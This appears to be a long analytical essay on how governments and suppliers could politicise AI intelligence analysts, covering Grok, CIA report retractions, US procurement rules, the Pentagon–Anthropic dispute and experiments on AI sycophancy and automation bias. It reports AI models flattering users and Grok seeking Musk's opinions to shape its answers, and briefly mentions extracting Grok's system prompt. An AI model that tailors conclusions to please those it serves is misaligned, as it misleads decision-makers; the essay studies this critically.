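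By early July xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By July 11 more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). Most of the changes came from short edits to the prompt, which The Decoder describes as quick and cheap, but the edits were evidently not very precise. "It's not that easy to control," the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times, quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*. He noted that Grok still criticised Musk every day.

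In the same week, users found that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's views even though nothing in its prompt told it to. In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject and a note that his stance could provide context "given his influence". It then answered "Israel". In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

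Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and found no mention of Musk. He guessed that Grok had identified itself as a product of xAI, connected xAI with Musk, and searched for Musk's opinion because it had been asked for one. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

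This looks a lot like anticipatory self-censorship, although Grok had no job to protect. An AI analyst might do the same if its prompt names the agency it works for and it can search the director's speeches.

The wording of the question mattered too. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments instead of the single word he had demanded. In Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment, a similarly small change in the request shifted a numerical estimate. Officials who ask for an assessment therefore have some control over its conclusion even if they can't change the model, its prompt or its files.

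### Removing reports from the files

An AI analyst inside an agency would probably search the agency's files and base its answer on what it found. Anyone who could remove a file could therefore change the answer without changing the model.

In February 2026, the CIA needed only an order from its director to withdraw 19 finished reports. It retracted 17 and recalled two for revision, according to The Independent's *Trump’s CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*. The agency was to delete the reports from its databases, and policymakers would no longer be able to read them, according to New Kerala's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"*, which cites the Washington Post. The CIA's announcement doesn't mention AI, so any effect on an AI system is an inference.

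One of the retracted reports, from 2021, judged that women were becoming key figures in violent white extremist movements across borders, particularly in propaganda and recruitment. If an official asked an AI analyst about this subject next year, the analyst would have to write from whatever reports remained, and might tell the official that the agency had little on it. A human analyst might remember reading the retracted report, though the agency would lose that knowledge when he retired.

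How much this matters depends on whether the report was any good. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) argues that it has held up. The paper cites Dallas Humber, an American woman who recruited and made propaganda for a terrorist network called the Terrorgram Collective and received a 30-year prison sentence in 2025. One case doesn't establish a trend, but the paper also cites European research that supports the report's judgment. However, a CIA official complained that two of the 19 reports relied on material from advocacy groups. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had been sending such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence".

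Agencies have to withdraw bad reports, and the CIA should have withdrawn Curveball's much sooner. But an agency could keep a withdrawn report in the archive with a notice explaining what was wrong with it, and an AI analyst could then cite both. If the agency deletes the report, later readers can't check whether the correction was justified.

The CIA's planned AI coworkers will compare drafts against the tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's report on Ellis's April speech. Curlee points out that the director of national intelligence can rewrite the directive that contains those standards. An AI reviewer could apply a new version to every draft the next morning, while human reviewers would take time to absorb it and some would probably object.

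### China's political requirements

China's regulations set political requirements for AI models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard describes how developers should test for this, including by checking that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions the developer has decided it must not answer.

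In Messing's comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Some of its English answers repeated official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". The comparison can't show how much of this comes from the regulations and how much from the text DeepSeek trained on, which censors had already shaped. Chinese platforms now use AI to block sensitive posts before they spread, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so developers can't collect those posts later.

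The 2023 measures apply to services for the public but exempt organisations that only use models internally. Under them, a Chinese military intelligence unit could run a model without these limits. It might well start from a domestic model whose developer had already trained it to comply, but it could also start from a foreign one. In 2024, researchers at institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence they had built on a version of Llama.

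A politically obedient model would be a poor adviser on the questions that matter most to its owners. Official Chinese statements present unification as the shared wish of people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait. A general who wants to know how hard Taiwan would resist an invasion needs a model that can contradict those statements. Removing the political training might not be enough. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a government represses people, the less useful information its data contain.

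China is unusually open about these demands, but the United States also has rules about the politics of the models its agencies buy.

### Settings that ask for candour

Using these controls is not improper in itself. Any government that employs an AI analyst must either decide what the analyst reads and how it should behave or accept the supplier's choices. Governments shape their human analysts too. According to The Independent, a CIA official said after the retractions that the agency had "retooled" its training for analysts.

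A government can also use the controls to ask for honesty. After it came to light that Grok had searched for Musk's opinions, xAI added a line to its prompt requiring that answers "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. An agency could give its AI analyst the same instruction about its director's beliefs. In several experiments, instructions against sycophancy reduced agreement with users, although they also made some models slower to accept good corrections.

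Written settings are also easier to investigate than informal pressure, such as a president raising an eyebrow at a briefer, which leaves no record. If the agency keeps every version of the system prompt, along with the date and author of each change, an investigator could see that an official had added "emphasise progress" a week before a presidential speech.

xAI made its prompts public, so outsiders spotted the February instruction and the company withdrew it. An intelligence agency would probably classify its prompts. The few people with permission to read them might work for the official who had ordered the change, and they would have careers to protect even though the AI analyst did not.

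In Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI had no hope of being an objective analyst in the Trump administration's deregulation drive because the people directing it had a partisan aim. They say other people could put the same technology to better use. They call for independent inspectors, backed by law, and note that the administration had fired independent inspectors general.

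An inspector of AI analysts would need the current prompt, a list of the files the agency had removed, and a copy of the model from before each round of further training, to ask both versions the same questions. The inspector would also need the search logs. Grok's system prompt, for example, gave no sign that the model was looking up Musk's opinions.

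## Shaping an AI analyst through the choice of supplier

A government that dislikes its AI analyst's answers can buy a different model. This gives the company that makes the model a financial incentive to please the government, even though the model itself has no income to lose.

Officials could put pressure on suppliers by announcing which kinds of model they will buy. A supplier might consider how much it could lose, guess what would displease its customer, and adjust its next model through further training or a new system prompt. Policymakers would then get more welcome assessments without having asked for them. American documents from 2025 and 2026 show the early steps in detail, but the last steps are mostly conjecture.

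### What the American rules require

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, as good analysts try to do. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

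That exception leaves plenty of room for sycophancy. A minister who asks why his party's policy is working has arguably prompted the partisan judgment himself. A model that gave him only the favourable facts could comply with the neutrality principle, although its compliance with the truth-seeking principle would be more doubtful.

The order also lets an agency end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model if the supplier breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time.

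In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) gave them until March 11, 2026 to set up a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. Suppliers must also offer a channel for such complaints, and an agency can terminate a supplier's contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on putting the principles into its own contracts.

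Much of this is sensible. Agencies may ask a supplier for its system prompts, its bias tests, its benchmark scores in several languages and any changes it made to comply with another government's regulations. The answers could reveal that a model repeats Beijing's views in Chinese. But Vought's list doesn't include changes made at the request of American officials, which someone investigating politicization in Washington would want to see first. Hickok (2026) also objects in Lawfare that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts only weakly.

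The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, which legally include systems used for intelligence activities. Many AI analysts would therefore be exempt. Vought only encourages agencies to apply the principles to these systems.

The Pentagon set its own policy in an AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, which ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses" (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department's AI office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would be a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy doesn't define objectivity. Hegseth also wanted models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications, and ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

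Hegseth's strategy also makes suppliers easier to replace. He wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and systems built so that the department can swap components quickly. This should make it easier for the military to drop a bad model, but also a candid one. He wrote that AI efforts would keep or lose their funding based mainly on usage and "mission impact". If usage counts for a lot, a model that officials enjoy consulting will have an advantage over one that annoys them, much as thumbs-up ratings favoured the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

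### Who decides what counts as neutral

A government may reasonably refuse to buy a slanted model. The order cites an AI model whose pictures changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which is inaccurate whatever one's politics.

Slant also shows up in measurements. One survey tracked Grok's political shift in July 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro favoured China most in Messing's comparison. Political slant therefore differs between suppliers and can change within days, so a government has good reason to test what it buys.

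These measurements don't show a buyer which answer is neutral. A survey question about the proper size of government has no agreed answer, so researchers can more easily measure how far a model has moved than how far it is from neutral. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice. The order names no ideology other than DEI, and all its examples concern race, sex or gender. Vought's restatement of the principle is more even-handed because it omits "such as DEI".

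Suppliers will also pay attention to what the president says. When he signed the order, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company trying to guess which answers will get it into trouble could learn more from those remarks than from the two principles.

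Critics worry that whoever defines neutrality can define it as agreement with their own views. Gabbard's office accused the analysts behind the Tren de Aragua assessment of politicizing intelligence. If an AI analyst had reached the same judgment under rules like Vought's, an official could have reported it as ideologically biased, and the supplier might have had to "correct" it. A fair review would re-examine the evidence about Venezuela, but the person in charge of the review might work for the official who complained.

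Vought suggests one test that mostly avoids this problem. The supplier asks the model pairs of matching political questions, for example about sanctions imposed by a Republican president and by a Democratic one, and checks whether it treats them alike, so nobody has to decide what the right answer is. The test should catch a model that favours one party, but a model that agreed equally readily with both could pass. An agency could therefore certify a model as neutral even though it tells all policymakers that they are right.

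### What the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over

In 2026 the government used its buying power, and much more, against the AI company Anthropic. The dispute was about what the military could use Anthropic's model Claude for, not about the content of Claude's assessments.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare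 reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The court's account of the facts includes no request that Anthropic change what Claude concludes about any country or event.

The government had a serious argument that a military can't comfortably depend on software whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

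Anthropic had answers to most of this. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Its limits were purely contractual. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation, and had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He told its representatives that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. He said that if the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency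 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Two courts have since ruled on the government's actions, under different laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk under the law at issue there. The court found that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but that these wider penalties were illegal. The judge noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract the day after the formal designation, writing "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage.

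On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain under a broader law from 2018 (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that the law covers a supplier who can manipulate a product to deny its function, even with "noble intentions". It reasoned that even if Anthropic had no remote switch, the company shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber". It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not meant to reach "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

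On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but the California ruling went against the wider bans.

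The courts' disagreement about motive matters for AI analysts. If the California judge is right, the government punished a supplier for publicly embarrassing it, much as leaders have retaliated against people who delivered unwelcome findings. If the appeals court is right, the Pentagon enforced a condition of purchase that any supplier could have read in advance. Either way, the case is good evidence that the government has leverage over a supplier, but it provides no evidence that an assessment was distorted.

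### From a contract to a changed model

The evidence gets weaker at each step from procurement rule to assessment.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Officials set conditions on the models they buy | Documented in the executive order, Vought's guidance and the Pentagon strategy |
| A supplier can lose heavily by refusing | Documented in the Anthropic dispute |
| Other suppliers expect similar treatment | Partly documented, for contract terms and public criticism |
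| A supplier changes its model to suit officials | A related change in which requests a model refuses; conjecture for its conclusions |
| Policymakers get more welcome assessments | Conjecture |

Anthropic feared that the full set of penalties would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence-related clients and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with doubts, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

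Trade associations told the California court that their members feared being treated as Anthropic was, without any prior findings or process. In the D.C. case, Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. None of them was talking about the content of assessments, but a company that fears a customer over one matter will probably be more careful about others.

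One minor episode shows a supplier adapting to a government customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. This was good customer service, since people who study diseases have to ask alarming questions. But the episode concerned which questions the model would answer. Changing its conclusions would be a much bigger step, and the argument that a supplier might do so rests on incentives.

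The Pentagon tests every new version of Claude before approving it. A supplier whose last model did badly on an objectivity benchmark would naturally choose training methods that raised the score. This would make the model more accurate if the benchmark consisted of questions with known answers. But if it consisted of officials' opinions of which answers sounded objective, the supplier would be in the position of Prendergast's worker, whose boss can check a report only against his own views. The supplier could then train the model to flatter officials without intending to.

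A supplier might also give in on one issue to protect another, as Helms did over Vietnam. A company could keep the two or three limits it has defended in public but let its model become more accommodating in classified work, which almost nobody outside the government would see.

Suppliers have some protection that analysts lack. An analyst who loses a security clearance may lose their only livelihood, whereas Anthropic had other customers and won a judgment less than six months after filing suit. Those customers also need accurate answers, so a company would risk losing business if it slanted the model it sells to everyone. But Anthropic already makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security users. There are good reasons to do this, such as avoiding the refusals that hampered the disease researchers. A separate government version could still drift towards the government's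 opinions without commercial customers finding out. A company can also more easily refuse a government contract if it keeps its other revenue, which Hegseth threatened when he tried to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

### Whether competition protects candour

With eight companies on the Pentagon's classified networks, a policymaker could in principle ask eight AI analysts the same question, but whether this helps depends on what happens to the answers he doesn't like.

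Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that an ally's government will survive the year. Eight models each estimate that chance honestly, with independent errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the policymaker reads all eight answers and averages them, the standard deviation of his error falls to

10 / √8 ≈ 3.5 percentage points

If he wants the government to survive and uses only the most optimistic answer, the expected result rises with the number of suppliers.

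| Suppliers to choose from | Average of the most optimistic answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 54% |

In this example, the policymaker has made an unlikely outcome likely just by choosing a supplier, even though no model is sycophantic and no company has distorted anything. Real models make many of the same mistakes as each other, so averaging their answers and shopping around would both have less effect than they do here.

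An agency's choice of supplier also affects the answers to many questions. If the agency renews the contract for whichever model its policymakers found most satisfactory, it may keep choosing one that favors their views, and the companies that lost can see what the winner did differently. Competition improves the qualities that customers can judge, and policymakers can judge speed, clarity and tone immediately but may have to wait years to learn whether a forecast was sound.

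An agency that bought from a single supplier couldn't shop around, but it would be left with that company's slant and nothing to compare it with. It would be better to keep several suppliers, put important questions to all of them and show policymakers the range of answers. Officials should also choose between suppliers based on their accuracy in past cases, scored by people who don't report to the policymakers, so that a company could win business by being candid.

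### Safeguard or unelected veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic's supporters would say that it refused to let an unreliable technology kill people or conduct mass surveillance. But Hegseth had other suppliers, so the refusal was not much of a veto or a safeguard. A company's refusal can't stop an operation or prevent much harm if the government can use a competitor's model instead. It makes a real difference only if the company has no close competitors or if they refuse too.

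Likewise, if an official asked a supplier to make its model more optimistic about a war and the supplier declined, the official could take the contract to a more compliant company. The refusal would still be useful if it left a record. Anthropic's emails with Michael became evidence in court, whereas a supplier that quietly complied would have no reason to tell anyone.

Suppliers' independence can also cause harm. Their executives have political opinions and business interests, have more say over a model's training than any official does, and can't be voted out. Grok searched for Elon Musk's views before answering a question about the Middle East, though no government had asked it to. An intelligence agency that accepted whatever its supplier built would replace its leader's bias with the company's. A government therefore needs the right to reject a model, and Vought's demand to see system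 prompts and bias tests is a reasonable way to exercise that right.

Anthropic wrote its two limits on use into its terms, where the Pentagon could read them, and the two sides argued about them for months before one walked away. A slant in the AI's analysis would not appear in any contract, whether the government or the company wanted it. An elected government has the stronger claim to decide what its military does, within the law, and a company has a fair claim to decide what it will sell, but neither should decide in advance what the evidence about a foreign country shows.

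One practical remedy would be to extend Vought's list of disclosures. Suppliers already have to tell an agency that asks whether they changed a model to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. They could also be required to record every request from an American official to change how a model answers factual questions, and their response, and give that record to the congressional intelligence committees. Many entries would be as harmless as the disease researchers' complaint, but a request to make the model "more balanced" about a particular war, sent a month before a contract came up for renewal, would look more suspicious.

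## Why leaders may trust a machine that agrees with them

A slanted assessment is most harmful when the policymaker believes it. Leaders have always had people around them who agree with everything, and sensible leaders learn to discount their agreement. When a loyal aide tells a president that his plan will work, the president knows that the aide admires him or wants to stay employed, so he learns little from the aide's support. An AI analyst might give the same answer, but it has no job to keep, so the president may count its agreement as independent confirmation.

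A leader could naturally make the mistake of trusting a model that agrees with him, because a model that learned to agree in training has no motive he could notice. He would have to allow for a tendency he can't see, in software that may have given him accurate answers all morning.

TechTarget describes the same risk in business. An AI assistant seems ideal to senior leaders who need somewhere private to test an argument before they announce it. If the assistant is agreeable, it can supply arguments for a chief executive's weak assumption and make the result look like objective analysis. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, 60% of executives said they regularly used AI to support their decisions.

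### How much a yes should count

Consider a leader who is 60% sure that a rival is preparing an attack. He asks a source that answers yes 80% of the time when such a claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. If the source answers yes, Bayes' rule gives

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%

A second source answers yes whatever the truth is. After hearing its yes, he should be

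0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 60%

sure, exactly as before. The error is to take the second source for the first and come away 80% sure.

Acting on this error could lead him to order many more mistaken strikes. Suppose he orders a strike only when he is at least 75% sure, and he faces 100 decisions like this one, with a real attack coming in 60 of them. The first source would answer yes in 48 of those 60 cases and in 12 of the other 40, so he would order 60 strikes, 12 of them by mistake. If he mistook the second source for the first, he would order 100 strikes, 40 of them by mistake.

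Real models don't agree with everything, so the table shows what happens if a model simply agrees with the leader on some share of questions and answers the rest as the first source would.

| Share of questions on which it simply agrees | How sure a yes should make him | How sure a no should leave him |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 30% |
| 25% | 73% | 30% |
| 50% | 68% | 30% |
| 75% | 63% | 30% |
| 100% | 60% | It never answers no |

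The model's agreement is less informative the more agreeable it is, but its disagreement doesn't lose value in this way, because in this example the model disagrees only when it is answering from the evidence. A leader who suspects that his AI analyst flatters him should therefore discount its agreement but not its disagreement. Most people would probably be tempted to do the opposite. The leader also doesn't know which row of the table applies to him.

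### What agreement does to the person who asked

The best evidence on this comes from ordinary people's quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had voted that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models were of GPT-4o's generation, so current rates may be different.

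The researchers then ran three experiments on 2,405 members of the American public. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma of this kind and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

People who received approval were more convinced that they were in the right. Their ratings were 62% and 43% higher in the imagined dilemmas and 25% higher, or about one point on a seven-point scale, in the real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality,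 trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

These experiments had no neutral condition. The AI either approved of people or disapproved of them, so part of the gap may come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which is a fair reason for leaving them out. But without them, nobody can tell from these results how far agreement raises a person's certainty above where it started, which is what matters in the example of the leader.

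In one of the experiments, researchers showed 801 people the same replies, but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those who were told an AI had written the replies rated them lower in quality and trusted them less, but were swayed just as much. This counts against the idea that people give a machine's agreement extra weight. It counts less against the worry about leaders, because the imagined human was a stranger with nothing to gain, whereas a president's aide has something to gain. A president who gives an AI analyst's agreement as much weight as a disinterested stranger's is giving it more weight than he would give the aide's.

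Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair" when the models had only echoed them. The replies had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, so a government that certifies its AI analyst as neutral could make any flattery more effective. The American purchasing rules come close to encouraging such certification.

The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the point of view of the other person in a quarrel, such as a spouse or sister. In an intelligence assessment, the other party would be a foreign government, whose view of the situation is usually what the leader most needs to know.

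### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Much of the research on it comes from aviation and medicine, but two related experiments used a military task.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

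People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. This is probably because a little knowledge makes people confident in the technology before they have learned how it fails. Many senior officials may be at this stage, since CETaS found that technical knowledge of AI varied greatly among British decision-makers. However, people changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst described as extensively tested and trained. The AI had more influence than the human only when both were described as still in training.

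In the second experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier sample who had been to university. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI and skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, whether the adviser was human or AI. The comparison group hardly distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in training.

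This suggests that training helps, though the comparison has problems. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% right in the practice rounds against the public's 52%, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. Results from cadets also may not apply to generals, and are even less likely to apply to ministers.

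Neither experiment involved a language model or a conversation, and both measured whether people changed their answers. People mostly do that when an adviser contradicts them, but a sycophantic model causes trouble by agreeing. A leader who trusts an AI too much may at least drop a mistaken belief when it contradicts him, but when it agrees, his answer stays the same and only his confidence rises, a change neither experiment recorded.

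Better models may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An AI analyst that gets the troop numbers right every day could win a minister's trust long before he asks it whether his own policy is working.

Analysts run the same risk of trusting the machine too much, before the minister sees anything. AI-written text tends to be fluent and sound authoritative, and an analyst with an hour left before a deadline may accept a draft that he would have questioned from a junior colleague. His reviewer then has to judge reasoning that neither of them worked through.

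### Believing only the welcome answers

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it otherwise. It differs from automation bias because the person doesn't trust the machine in general.

Two Dutch experiments distinguished between the two faults. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias. But in the second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the design with civil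 servants. They ran that version soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped tax officials wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, which may have made the participants unusually careful.

The evidence for selective adherence is mixed, and it is weakest among the participants who most resemble policymakers. But no participant's career depended on the answer, whereas a leader's often does by the time he asks for an assessment.

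Selective adherence can do harm even if the AI analyst is completely honest. Take the leader who is 60% sure and give him only the first source, the one that answers from the evidence. It will answer yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time. If he gives both answers their proper weight, a yes takes him to 80% and a no to 30%, and on average he is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

sure, as he should be. If he accepts every yes and blames every no on the software, a no leaves him at 60%, and the average becomes

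0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%

Consulting an honest machine has made the leader overconfident. A sycophantic one that he mistook for honest would bring his confidence to 80% every time, so removing the sycophancy would solve only part of the problem.

### When officials distrust the machine

The group closest to real policymakers was suspicious of AI. For its 2024 study, CETaS ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior British officials handled a fictional threat to an election, using invented results from an AI classification system. They questioned these results much harder than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and they wanted corroboration from sources that didn't depend on AI. They trusted the system more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would have used its results to start an investigation,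 but not as the only basis for a serious decision.

The study had only sixteen participants, and they knew researchers were watching them, which CETaS accepts may have changed how they behaved. Officials may also find it easier to stay wary of a classifier than of an assistant that answers a minister's questions in good prose. The researchers expected officials to ask for less reassurance as AI became part of daily life, which it has in the two and a half years since.

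Leaders are right to seek corroboration, but they can do it badly. If a leader asks the AI analyst and then a loyal aide, and both agree with him, he seems to have two sources. But their agreement doesn't corroborate his opinion if both were responding to it.

General distrust of machines would at least slow a leader down, but he may apply it only to answers he dislikes. CETaS gives the example of decision-makers who ignore one AI system's output because a different system has recently failed in a well-publicised case. A leader who wants to reject an unwelcome assessment will nearly always have a recent failure to cite.

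Leaders can also reject an AI's answer more easily than a human analyst's, because they don't have to face the analyst at the next meeting. They only have to say that the software made a mistake, which is often true.

It is harder to say how often people reject good advice from machines. Kahn and colleagues report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that excessive distrust was more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably much too high, because the trials they counted seem to include people whose first answer was already right and who kept it because the AI agreed. The number of trials counted is roughly the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice.

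Their historical example is more persuasive. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew were expecting an attack and, under extreme stress, rejected the conflicting identification in favour of their own wrong judgment.

### Training the people who read the answers

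Military writers have started to treat sycophancy as a problem of its own. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that sycophantic AI would at first aggravate officers' existing biases and would over time lead whole organisations to trust it too much. Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), a summary from the research centre where Kwik works, gives the example of an officer whose AI assistant tells him that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) warns that the Pentagon's language-model tools could weaken their users' judgment.

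Kwik recommends both retraining the models and training their users, because developers can never remove sycophancy completely. Officers could learn to avoid wording that invites agreement, for example by asking what is in a building instead of asking the AI to confirm that it is empty. The advice is sensible, but the argument is theoretical and doesn't show how well such training works. The labelling experiment by Cheng and colleagues is discouraging, because people who knew that an AI had written the reply thought less of it for that reason but were still swayed. A specific warning about sycophancy might work better than a general label, but the experiment did not test one.

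CETaS proposes giving ministers and their staff basic training in AI, and a short expert briefing just before any high-stakes meeting that depends on AI-enriched intelligence. The assessment would stay in plain language, with technical details available on request. Analysts would summarize a system's technical record as its accuracy and past consistency, then reduce those to a single rating of statistical confidence.

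A busy reader needs something that simple. One official told the researchers that a report has gone wrong if it takes any skill to interpret, and Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had struggled with statistics and graphs as prime minister. But a system could score well on accuracy and consistency across thousands of routine questions and still lean towards the minister's view on the few he cares about. A high rating would then encourage him to believe the answers he should trust least. The briefings would also be optional, so a minister who already had the answer he wanted could skip them.

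An agency could add a line to the assessment stating whether the model had seen the minister's opinion, or a question that revealed it, before answering. The minister would need no technical knowledge to understand this, since he already gives less weight to agreement from an aide who has heard his opinion.

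## What happens when many offices rely on the same agreeable system

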